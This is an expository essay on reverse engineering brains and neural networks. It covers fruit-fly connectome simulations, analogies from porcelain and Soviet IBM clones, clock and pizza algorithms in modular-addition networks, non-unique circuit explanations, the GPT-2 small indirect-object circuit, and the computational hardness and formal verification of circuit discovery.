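### The fruit fly's wiring diagram

In 2024 a consortium published the wiring diagram, or connectome, of a female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons. Jonas and Kording had doubted that a connectome alone would be enough to understand function. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, tested how much a connectome could reveal about function.

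They simulated 127,400 neurons with the simplest commonly used model. Each neuron has a voltage that drifts back to a resting level, and the neuron fires when its voltage reaches a threshold. When a neuron fires, it raises or lowers the voltage of each neuron it connects to, in proportion to the number of synapses between them. Whether it raises or lowers the voltage depends on which chemical it is predicted to release. All the neurons have the same properties, taken from earlier work. The only number left to set was how much a single synapse changes the voltage.

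They then turned on the sugar-sensing neurons, and a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's mouthpart fired. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, the motor neuron fired in only one of 100 simulations, so the result depended on the actual wiring.

The stronger test was on living flies. The model predicted whether activating each of 106 cell types would make a fly extend its mouthpart, and Shiu and colleagues checked by activating each type with light. Extension occurred for 10 of the 11 types predicted to cause it and for 4 of the 95 predicted not to. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, but predicting "no" every time would have been right about 92. The more informative result is that the model identified 10 of the 14 effective types with only one false alarm.

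The model's mistakes show what the wiring leaves out. The researchers' best guess is that one cell type, called Phantom, releases the mouthpart circuit from inhibition by inhibiting another inhibitory cell. In the model, all neurons are silent until something activates them, so inhibiting a silent cell changes nothing. Another type, Usnea, appears to depend on signalling molecules that the model doesn't include. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault adds in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that a connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not their exact strength, their delay or the electrical properties of the cells.

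Shiu and colleagues did better with the fly than Jonas and Kording did with the chip, even though they knew much less about the fly's parts than was known about the chip's. They knew which cells taste sugar and which one moves the mouth, chose a simple behaviour, and tested each prediction with an intervention. They could also check their model against ten cell types from earlier experiments. According to Mineault, flies are also easier because wiring determines much of what their brains do and is similar from fly to fly, whereas learning matters more in the mammalian cortex. But the lobster circuits suggest that other settings could produce similar results, so the model's success doesn't show that its uniform neurons are realistic. Shiu and colleagues say that its absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate.

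In September 2026 researchers published the first complete wiring diagram of a male fly's central nervous system, including the nerve cord, which carries signals between the brain and the body. Within days, videos appeared of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most don't show the wiring turning sensation into movement. The one that played the music game Beat Saber had been trained heavily on a single track and made little use of what it saw. Others trained a flexible program on top of the wiring, and such a program can produce the wanted behaviour whatever the wiring is. Shiu and colleagues' shuffling test checks for this. The company Eon Systems has gone further, claiming to have connected a whole fly brain to a simulated body, but The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted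 that the company had released only a brain model based on Shiu and colleagues' paper, not the connection to the body.

Mason McGill of the Janelia research campus and his colleagues made a more careful attempt. In 2024, McGill and a team from Tübingen had combined the wiring of the fly's visual system with a guess about its purpose. They trained a network with that wiring to detect moving objects, and its predictions of individual neurons' activity agreed with recordings from real flies. According to 许 (2026) in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*, the Janelia group presented a model with a body at a neuroscience conference in 2026. They connected neurons in the nerve cord to each of 96 leg muscles and to thousands of bristles and other sensors. When they prompted the virtual fly to walk left or right, a group of neurons that run from the brain to the nerve cord became active in a pattern similar to that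 in live flies, and activating those neurons made the virtual fly turn. Other researchers were still waiting to try the model.

### Porcelain and mainframes

In *Modern Alchemy*, Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij argue that "reverse engineering" refers to two incompatible activities, and that neuroscientists run into problems when they mix them.

One kind of reverse engineering is copying a substance. Europeans spent centuries trying to reproduce Chinese porcelain, through alchemy and industrial espionage, before an alchemist in Saxony made true porcelain in 1708. The task is to find ingredients and a method that produce a material with the same relevant properties as the original. Because few recipes work, comparing the properties is a good test, and each further match adds evidence.

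In the late 1960s the Soviet Union and its allies set out to reverse engineer IBM's System/360 mainframes, and they had a working series by 1971. Their machines had to run every program the originals ran and give the same output for every input, but the insides could be completely different. One model in the series had instruction circuits that apparently came from no Western machine. Infinitely many designs would do, so similarity between the internals is neither necessary nor informative, just as two very different computers can show the same film and two identical laptops can show different ones.

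Guest and colleagues complain that many researchers say the mind is a computer and then judge their models by how well the internals correlate with brain recordings, as if the mind were porcelain. They include Jonas and Kording among those who mix the two views, quoting their remark that the right structure would be easy to test if one could hypothesise it.

The 6502's averaged activity resembled a brain's, and its transistors had tuning curves like those of neurons, but the chip works nothing like a brain. Similar recordings are therefore poor evidence that two systems compute in the same way.

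The recovery of the 6502 counts against the claim that the two methods are incompatible. James and colleagues copied the chip as a physical object, shape by shape, and checked the copy against photographs. The copy then ran the original games. A copy with the same working parts and connections will behave the same way, but a system that behaves the same way may have different parts. This is a reason to combine the methods carefully, not to keep them apart.

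Guest and colleagues' second definition also sets a different goal from the one at issue here. The Soviet engineers wanted a replacement for IBM's machine, so they didn't need to know how it worked inside. But the fact that other machines could do the same job differently doesn't explain how a particular machine works. The 6502 has a decoder in a certain place, and opening the chip or jamming its transistors provides evidence about that. Jonas and Kording's remark about structure makes sense as part of this third project, finding out how a particular machine works.

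Guest and colleagues argue that nobody can literally reverse engineer something that nobody engineered. Those who copied IBM's machines could use manuals, licences and stolen documents, but no such hints exist for a brain. Guest and colleagues would rather call work on brains ordinary scientific theory and modelling. Shiu and colleagues' results fit that description well, so this part of the disagreement is largely about what to call the work.

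The hobbyists had the 6502's published instructions and knew the conventions of chip design. Without these, they might have got no further than a list of its 3,510 transistors. A trained neural network can be inspected as fully as the simulated chip, but it comes with no published instructions or design conventions.

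## Modular addition: the same answers from different algorithms

On a twelve-hour clock, three hours after 10 is 1, because the count starts again after 12. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small neural networks to add numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. They then worked out the networks' algorithm from the weights.

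There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, so we could ask them all, and no rare behaviour could stay hidden as it did in Moore's combination lock. But, as with the doubling devices, we can't tell from the answers which method produced them. A network might look them up, or add in the ordinary way and subtract 113 when the total is 113 or more.

The network was trained on only 30% of the questions. It soon answered those correctly but failed on the others until, after about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. (Researchers call this kind of delayed jump "grokking".) A network that had merely stored the answers it saw could not do this, but the jump doesn't show what the network does instead.

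### Adding angles

The network has the same kinds of parts as a language model, but only one layer. A table of weights called the embedding turns each number into a list of 128 values. Four attention heads and 512 ReLU neurons process these lists, and output weights then give each of the 113 possible answers a score. Nanda and colleagues found this algorithm:

1. The embedding places each number on a circle. The number a gets the angle wa, and the network stores the cosine and sine of that angle. The step w is 2πk/113, so the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle k times, and k is called the frequency.
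2. The attention heads and neurons combine the two angles using the identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each possible answer c, the output weights use a similar identity to compute cos(w(a+b−c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer.
4. The network does this for several frequencies and adds the results.

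The network never has to subtract 113, because an angle that passes 360° comes back to where it started.

Take 3 + 5 modulo 7, with a frequency of 1. Each step is 360°/7, or about 51.4°. The number 3 is at 154.3°, with cosine −0.90 and sine 0.43, and 5 is at 257.1°, with cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97. The first identity gives 0.62 for the cosine of the combined angle and the second gives 0.78 for its sine. Those are the cosine and sine of 51.4°, the position of the number 1, and 8 does leave a remainder of 1. The scores for the seven possible answers are:

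| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Sum | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

With one frequency, the right answer's score exceeds the next highest by only 0.38; with two, the lead is 1.60. Modulo 113, a single frequency would give a lead of only about 0.0015. The trained network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Frequency 14 gives a score of 0.998 to an answer that is wrong by 8, but frequency 35 gives the same answer −0.990.

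### Evidence from weights and removals

Nanda and colleagues found the circles with a Fourier transform, which splits a list of numbers into waves. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had a noticeable size in the embedding, and the later parts of the network used five of those six.

Two of the attention heads do some of the multiplying. How much each attends to the first number rather than the second is a wave, and this attention multiplies the values the head copies, producing terms like cos(wa)cos(wb). The other two heads mainly make the embedded values larger. For 433 of the 512 neurons, products of waves at a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in activation. The output weights consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, with an error below 0.55%.

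They then tested this account by changing the network and measuring its loss, a number that falls as the network gives the correct answer a higher probability. The original loss was 0.00000024. Replacing the 433 neurons with their formulas raised it by 3% and left the accuracy unchanged. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss much worse, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing the ten directions from the neurons' output raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than guessing at random.

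Removing everything except the five frequencies from the scores improved the loss by 70%, which suggests that the rest is noise left over from training. The formula explains about 95% of the variance in the scores, so it describes how the network gets the answers right but not everything the network computes.

Four more networks, trained the same way from different random starting weights, used the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each. One used 40, 44 and 53. The addition table does not show which frequencies a network uses.

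The method depended on looking for waves with the numbers in the right order. Networks also learn to multiply modulo a prime, but Fourier analysis of these networks found all the frequencies at once, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this result to the order in which the analysis took the numbers. Modulo 7, the successive powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. Place these numbers in that order on a six-hour clock, starting at position 0, and multiplying two of them means adding their positions. For 2 × 6, positions 2 and 3 add up to position 5, which holds the number 5, the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. With the numbers in this order, the embedding again has only a few frequencies. Researchers had every weight from the start, but they could see this pattern only in suitable coordinates.

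### The clock and the pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a second algorithm, found in similar networks trained to add modulo 59. The first algorithm, which the paper calls the clock, has to multiply values from the two numbers, and attention makes that possible. When the researchers fixed the attention to weight both numbers equally, the neurons received only the sum of the two embeddings, and the network learned the second algorithm instead.

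This network also places the numbers on a circle, but it then takes the midpoint of a and b. The midpoints for all pairs with the same sum are on one line through the centre. The lines for different sums divide the disc into slices, hence the name "pizza". Each line is at half the angle of its sum, so the network must still double the angle. If the midpoint has coordinates x and y, then |x| − |y| is roughly its distance from the centre times the cosine of twice its angle. A ReLU layer can compute this because |x| = relu(x) + relu(−x). The trained networks use a more complicated version of the same idea.

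The two algorithms give a possible answer c these scores at each frequency:

- clock: cos(w(a+b−c))
- pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor in the pizza's score is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. It is the same for every c, so it shrinks all the scores together and leaves the highest one in first place. Here are four questions whose answer is 1 modulo 7, with a frequency of 1:

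| Question | Clock's score for 1 | Pizza's score for 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 + 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 3 + 5 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 2 + 6 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

The pizza algorithm is therefore least reliable for numbers nearly opposite each other on the circle, whose midpoint is close to the centre. The network compensates by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one circle can be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one of the circles in the embedding, accuracy fell to 32.8%.

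They isolated each circle of this network and compared its scores with both formulas. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the clock formula about 75%. They also measured how a small change to each number's embedding affects the scores. The pizza averages the two embeddings first, so changing either one has the same effect, while in the clock the effect of changing one number's embedding depends on the other number. On a scale where 100% means identical effects, the network with fixed attention scored 99.4% and an ordinary network scored 33.4%.

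Someone who sees only the chosen answers cannot tell a clock network from a pizza network, even after asking all 3,481 questions. With the scores as well, they can tell the two apart without looking inside either network, by checking whether the score of the right answer depends on the difference between a and b. Whether behaviour can distinguish the two algorithms therefore depends on whether the developer returns the scores or only the top answer.

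The scores only partly identify the algorithm. Zhong and colleagues prove that any method that combines the two numbers' cosines and sines symmetrically, using only addition and scaling, produces a factor of cos(w(a−b)/2). This factor in the scores therefore suggests that the network adds the two points first, but it doesn't show what the network does next. In principle, a clock could also include a final step that multiplies its scores by the pizza's factor, much as a parallel memory search can produce the same response times as a serial one. Slightly changing the embeddings would not expose every imitation either, but someone who can read the weights could look for the extra step.

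Small changes in architecture determined which algorithm a network learned. As the researchers increased the strength of attention, the learned algorithm changed quite sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks made the switch at higher attention strengths. Many networks fitted neither description. Only about 34% of the one-layer networks, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, passed a strict test for circular embeddings. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and the researchers left their algorithms for later study.

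### One network, thousands of explanations

Full access helped with the clock and the pizza because the investigators could compare two definite candidates. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests would leave just one explanation if someone tried every candidate. They chose a network small enough to make this possible, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output. It computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is on when exactly one input is on.

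They first looked for circuits, the subsets of the network that can do the task alone. They tested every possible subset of neurons and connections by deleting the rest of the network, and found 85 that still gave the right answers. They then interpreted each circuit by assigning a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to each neuron, so that the gates matched the neurons' activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

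A simpler network shows how one neuron can be two different gates. Suppose one neuron outputs a + b, another outputs 2 − a − b, and the network's answer is the smaller of the two. With both inputs off, the neurons output 0 and 2 and the answer is 0. With one input on, both output 1 and the answer is 1. With both on, they output 2 and 0 and the answer is 0. To treat the neurons as gates, an investigator has to choose a cut-off:

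- If any value above 0 counts as on, the first neuron means "at least one input is on" and the second means "not both are on". The answer is on when both neurons are.
- If only 2 counts as on, the first neuron means "both inputs are on" and the second means "neither is on". The answer is on when neither neuron is.

Both readings are right for all four inputs, but an intervention can distinguish them. If someone leaves both inputs off but sets the first neuron to 1, the network's answer becomes 1. The first reading predicts this, while the second predicts that the answer stays 0 because the second neuron is still on.

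Méloux and colleagues' second strategy uses interventions of this kind. They start from a candidate algorithm and look for groups of neurons that could hold its intermediate results. They run the network on two inputs, copy a group's activations from one run into the other, and check that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. They tried two algorithms for XOR and found 159 places in the network where one or the other passed every such test. Both algorithms passed somewhere, so even perfect results under intervention did not identify the algorithm or its location.

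When the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons wide, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one valid location for an algorithm. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, though not beyond four gates. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the small final part alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

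These counts may make the problem look worse than it is. A circuit passed if its answers were right, even if its scores differed from the full network's, and a test that compared scores would probably reject many of them. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, under which an explanation has to cover every state of the network and justify each part it leaves out. They say it remains open whether the same problem affects large models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports the same problem in language models with up to 1.4 billion weights, and *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that two common ways of disabling neurons gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

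### Does an explanation have to be unique?

One reply is that several valid explanations are harmless if each lets people predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues discuss this view without fully adopting it. They point out that classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which rest on different basic quantities and give the same predictions. They also describe a dispute over a method for finding algorithms inside networks. Critics showed that its interventions could activate pathways the network normally doesn't use, which would misrepresent how it works. The method's defenders answered, among other things, that people could still use its explanations to predict and control the network's behaviour.

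This reply seems good when the explanations agree about everything one wants to predict. The clock and pizza algorithms give the same answers, but only someone who knows that a network uses the pizza would expect it to be fragile on nearly opposite numbers. The two readings of the small XOR network also make the same predictions until someone changes a neuron. An investigator who wants to edit a network, or predict how it will respond to unusual inputs, therefore can't assume that two explanations are interchangeable just because both passed the same tests.

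Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't guarantee a single answer either. In the XOR networks, simplicity did not narrow the candidates to one, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a quite different explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a case where two groups of researchers analysed the same network, trained on a task similar to modular addition, and proposed contradictory mechanisms. It recommends comparing such explanations on several criteria. Besides simplicity, the most important are whether an explanation predicts new data and whether it is "hard to vary", meaning that small changes to it would make it worse. These criteria give researchers better reasons for choosing, but they can't guarantee that only one explanation will remain.

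### Do trained networks converge?

The pizza algorithm was a counterexample to the universality hypothesis, the idea that networks trained on the same task learn the same features and circuits. Several later papers argue that the networks are more alike than they seemed. A pair of positions, one on each of two circles, corresponds to a point on a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) argues that clock and pizza networks compute their scores from this torus in the same way, and that the pizza's disc is a flattened torus. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a common algorithm based on approximate cosets, which are roughly evenly spaced sets of numbers. With frequency 14 modulo 113, for instance, the numbers 0, 8, 16 and 24 are next to one another on the circle.

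The circles also appear in other kinds of network. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) trained a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, to do modular addition with pictures of numbers. The model also learned periodic features and used trigonometric identities to combine them.

Whether these networks share an algorithm depends partly on how detailed the description is. A description that covers both the clock and pizza algorithms applies to more networks, but it omits whether a network multiplies its inputs or averages them, which an investigator needs to know to predict the network's weak spots. Most of the evidence for convergence comes from modular addition.

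On another task, the networks differed in a way that no relabelling would remove. He, Wu and colleagues (*Same behavior, different mechanism*, 2026) trained 30 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to report whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. They then looked for the smallest group of units that carried this information, by copying the units' activations from a run on a different sequence and checking whether the network's answer changed to match. A group qualified if this worked in more than 90% of cases. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

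They also constructed two small systems, one with feedback loops and one without, whose outputs have exactly the same probabilities at a fixed delay after the input. No number of trials can distinguish the two systems if one records only inputs and outputs at that delay. If one also records a single internal unit, the odds reach 20 to 1 for the right system after about 17 trials. Recording all four units takes about four trials to reach the same odds.

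## One circuit in GPT-2 small: finding it and proving it

Researchers can run a modular addition network on every possible input, and they can test every possible circuit in a tiny XOR network. They can do neither with GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has 124 million weights and 144 attention heads, with twelve heads in each of its twelve layers. That is very small by current standards, but the heads alone form 2¹⁴⁴ subsets, or about 2 × 10⁴³. To learn which heads do what, researchers have to pick a narrow task and trace it through the network.

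### The task

The task researchers have studied most in GPT-2 small is completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is Mary, the indirect object of "gave", so the task is called indirect object identification. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, chose it partly because a simple method solves it: find the names, drop any that occurs twice, and answer with the one that is left. They filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects, and measured how far the model's logit for the right name exceeded its logit for the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

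That comparison overstates the model's performance because it ignores every other word. The model gave the right name an average probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts its accuracy at about 80%, presumably because the model sometimes gives a higher probability to a word that is neither name.

### Tracing the answer backwards

At each token position, an attention head divides its attention among the tokens so far, in shares that add up to 100%, and copies a mixture of the information stored at their positions in the same proportions. It adds the result to the current position's running list of numbers, which all later layers read. The final state of this list at the last word, "to", determines the logits.

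Wang and colleagues found the important heads by activation patching, which means running the network on two prompts, copying one component's activation from the second run into the first, and seeing how the output changes. Their second prompt had the same wording as the first but three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to", so the heads' activations on it carry no information about whether to prefer Mary or John.

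Suppose Mary's lead over John is 3.0, and three heads contribute 2.0, 1.5 and −0.5 to it. Replacing the first head's output with its output from the second prompt lowers the lead to 1.0, and doing the same to the third head raises it to 3.5. But if the second head gets its information from the first, replacing the first head's output also removes the second head's contribution, and the lead falls to −0.5. To separate these effects, Wang and colleagues developed path patching, which changes what the first head sends to one chosen destination without changing what it sends to other heads.

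They started from the logits and worked backwards. Three heads in the tenth and eleventh layers directly raised the right name's lead. These heads paid 59% of their attention to Mary on average, and they copied whatever name they attended to. In a test of copying, the name a head attended to was among its five highest-scoring outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Next they looked for heads that influence where these three direct their attention, and then for heads that influence those. They ended up with 26 heads:

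| Heads | Number | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads | 9 | Detect that John has appeared before, and where |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 4 | Steer the name movers away from John |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to Mary and copy her name to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

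The duplicate-token and induction heads work at the second "John". The induction heads rely on the previous-token heads, which work at the word after the first "John". Together these heads pass on the position of the first "John", and the S-inhibition heads carry it to the last word. There it makes the name movers avoid that position, so most of their attention goes to Mary. Wang and colleagues checked this by patching in outputs from sentences where the repeated name was in a different place. This reduced the lead at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. When they changed the names but kept their positions, the effect was less than 8% as large. The heads therefore mostly pass on a location, not the name "John".

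Other parts of the account are less complete. Researchers already knew that induction heads continue patterns from earlier in the text, but Wang and colleagues did not work out how these heads produce the position signal in this task. They also did not analyse the layers of ordinary neurons, although disabling all of these layers except the first stops the model from doing the task.

### Checking the circuit

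When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, the lead fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. This makes it risky to judge a component by removing it. On the 6502, jamming a transistor could make it look specific to one game when it wasn't, and here removing the heads that normally produce the answer made them look almost unnecessary. Wang and colleagues suspect the backup heads come from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

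They tested the circuit in three ways. First, to test its faithfulness, they disabled everything outside the circuit and compared its lead with the full model's. The circuit's lead was 0.46 lower, or 87% of the full model's.

Faithfulness can't show whether a circuit is complete. If two separate groups of heads can each produce the answer, a circuit that includes only one group passes the test but would wrongly suggest that the model fails without that group. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and checked whether the two still performed alike. They did when the removed heads were chosen at random or made up a whole class from the table. But a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal left the circuit and the model up to 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original lead. These sets usually mixed several classes and had no obvious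 interpretation.

The third test, minimality, checked whether every head is needed. Each of the 26 made a difference of at least 1% of the lead in some situation. A simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup or negative name movers, scored better on faithfulness, with a gap of 0.1 instead of 0.46. It did worse on the easier completeness tests, which removed random heads or whole classes, but the worst-case search found equally large failures in both circuits. So only the easier tests support including the other 13 heads.

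### The score depends on how the rest is removed

To disable a head, an investigator has to replace its output with something. Later parts of the network may rely on the head's usual output, and Wang and colleagues found that replacing it with zeros gave noisy results. They instead used the head's average output over sentences with the same template and three unrelated names. This keeps information about the grammar and removes information about which name occurs twice.

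A small example shows how much this choice can matter. Suppose the circuit outputs a, a head outside it outputs b, and a later neuron computes relu(a + b − 2). On the test sentences a is 1 and b is always 2, so the neuron outputs 1. Now disable the outside head:

- If b becomes 0, the neuron outputs 0, and the circuit seems to do nothing.
- If b becomes its average over similar sentences, which is 2, the neuron outputs 1, and the circuit seems perfect.
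- If b becomes its average over all kinds of text, say 1.5, the neuron outputs 0.5.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined many such choices and found that faithfulness scores are very sensitive to seemingly unimportant changes. They concluded that a score reflects the researchers' methods as well as the circuit's parts, because the removal method determines what task the circuit has to do. An 87% score therefore means little without a description of that method, and two circuits are comparable only if researchers removed the rest of the model in the same way.

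### Why finding the smallest circuit is hard

Tracing a circuit by hand takes a lot of skilled work, so researchers would like an algorithm to do it. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, asked how hard this problem is for a computer that can read every weight. They studied layered networks of ReLU neurons with an on-or-off output, and two questions:

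- Is there a circuit of at most a given size that gives the same output as the whole network on one particular input?
- Is there one that gives the same output on every possible input?

They proved that both are NP-hard. One proof turns a known hard problem, finding a large group of people who all know one another, into a question about circuits. For a group of four, the network has one input neuron, a neuron for each person that copies the input, and a neuron for each pair of acquaintances that switches on only if both people's neurons are on. The output neuron switches on if at least six pair neurons do. A circuit that keeps the output on needs six pair neurons and the neurons of everyone in those pairs. Four people form six pairs of acquaintances only if they all know one another, so a circuit of 1 + 4 + 6 + 1 = 12 neurons exists exactly when there is such a group. A fast method for finding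 the smallest circuit would therefore find such groups quickly too.

Looking only for small circuits doesn't remove the difficulty. Trying every set of k neurons out of n takes roughly nᵏ steps, and Adolfi and colleagues proved, under a standard assumption, that no method can avoid having k in the exponent of n. They also showed that no efficient method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within whatever percentage one chooses. They concluded that being able to see and change everything in a network does not by itself make questions about it efficient to answer.

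This is the strongest argument against assuming that reading internals is the easier route, but it is a worst-case result. The networks in the proofs are built to encode a hard puzzle, and a trained network may have a structure that makes its circuits easier to find. The 2024 proofs also leave open whether an efficient method could guarantee a circuit of, say, at most twice the smallest size. Adolfi and colleagues suggest looking for methods that exploit extra knowledge about a network's structure, or restrictions on its design.

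The choice of units also affects how many combinations a computer can test. Testing every trio among thousands of neurons takes a lot of computation, but GPT-2 small has only 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 trios. A computer can test all of these, but not all of the roughly 3 × 10²⁸ sets of 26 heads.

### Circuits with guarantees

Another response is to ask for less than the smallest circuit. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four meanings of "minimal", using a toy network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that are each on or off. It combines the outputs of six parts with XOR, which is on when an odd number of them are on:

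| Part | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | x₂ | x₁ | x₁ | x₁ XOR x₂ | x₁ XOR x₂ | always off |

Parts 2 and 3 cancel, as do parts 4 and 5, so the network's answer is always x₂. All of the following circuits give the same answer:

- Parts 1 to 5 form a quasi-minimal circuit, because removing at least one part, such as part 1, breaks it.
- Parts 1, 2 and 3 form a locally minimal circuit. Removing any one of them breaks it, but removing 2 and 3 together does not.
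- Parts 2 and 4 form a subset-minimal circuit, because nothing smaller inside it works.
- Part 1 alone is the smallest circuit.

An investigator who stops at one of the first three could honestly report it as minimal and miss that part 1 is sufficient on its own.

The weaker kinds take much less computation to find. According to Hadad and colleagues, Adolfi and colleagues showed in a 2025 paper how to find a quasi-minimal circuit with very few checks. For 144 heads in a fixed order, the search starts with the full model, which works, and the empty one, which doesn't. Testing the circuit halfway between them shows which half of the order contains a change from working to failing, and about eight such tests find two neighbouring circuits, one working and one not. The working circuit fails without the one head by which they differ, but its other heads may be useless. Finding a locally minimal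 circuit can take a number of checks proportional to the square of the number of parts.

Hadad and colleagues also replaced sampling with proof, because a circuit that matches the full network on a thousand test images may differ from it on the next one. They fed the same input to the network and a copy of the circuit, then used a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no input in a given region breaks a rule. The rule was that the two outputs stay within a chosen distance of each other. A second version of the test proves that the circuit still works whatever values the removed parts could take for any input in the region. In experiments on standard image-recognition networks from verification research, arbitrarily small changes to an image broke circuits that other researchers' sampling methods would have accepted, while their own circuits came with a proof. The proofs cover small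 regions around chosen images, and nobody has shown that they can be extended to the full range of sentences a language model might read.

### Three heads in one model, two in its siblings

He and colleagues, whose parity networks appeared in the previous section, returned to GPT-2 small and the Mary-and-John task to ask, more narrowly, how few heads one has to change to change the model's answer.

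They ran the model on pairs of prompts that differed only in the repeated name. One ends "John gave a drink to" and the other "Mary gave a drink to", so the right answers are opposite. They then took the outputs of a set of attention heads at the last word of the second prompt and copied them into the run on the first. The swap succeeded if the model preferred the second prompt's answer. They called a set of heads sufficient if the swap succeeded on more than 90% of prompt pairs.

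To choose candidates, they first found the 14 heads that had the most effect on their own. They then tested all 16,384 subsets of those 14 on 2,048 prompt pairs, which took 33.6 million swaps for each model. They did the same with GPT-2 small and five other models that share its layer plan and were trained by another group. Those five used one training recipe and differed only in the random numbers that set the training going. All six prefer the right name at least 98.9% of the time. Here is the success rate of the best set of each size:

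| Model | One head | Two heads | Three heads | Four heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 7.2% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 98.2% |
| Seed 21 | 42.3% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Seed 49 | 37.5% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 99.9% |
| Seed 81 | 47.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Seed 343 | 31.4% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| Seed 777 | 29.0% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 100% |

GPT-2 small needs three heads and each of the other models needs two. He and his colleagues tested every head and every pair among all 144 to check that they hadn't missed a smaller set by limiting the search to 14 candidates. In GPT-2 small no pair exceeded 46.6%, and in each of the other models exactly one pair passed. They didn't need to test all 487,344 trios, because one working trio among the 364 in the pool was enough to show that three heads suffice.

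The number of heads needed depends on the threshold. At 95%, GPT-2 small needs four heads and two of the other models need three. In one of the models, the number needed at 95% changed from two to three and back to two over the second half of training, while accuracy stayed between 97% and 99%. A difference of one head is therefore weaker evidence that two models work differently than it might seem. The gap between GPT-2 small's best pair of heads and the other models' best pairs is much larger, and no reasonable threshold removes it.

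### How much evidence a claim needs

An investigator usually can't test every case and has to rely on a finite number of trials. He and colleagues worked out how many trials a claim about a mechanism needs. Their central quantity, the information distance D*, is the average evidence that one trial provides against the closest mechanism that would make the claim false, if the investigator chooses the best mix of experiments. To be sure of eventually confirming a true claim, with a risk of at most α of confirming a false one, an investigator needs on average at least log(1/α)/D* trials (using the natural logarithm).

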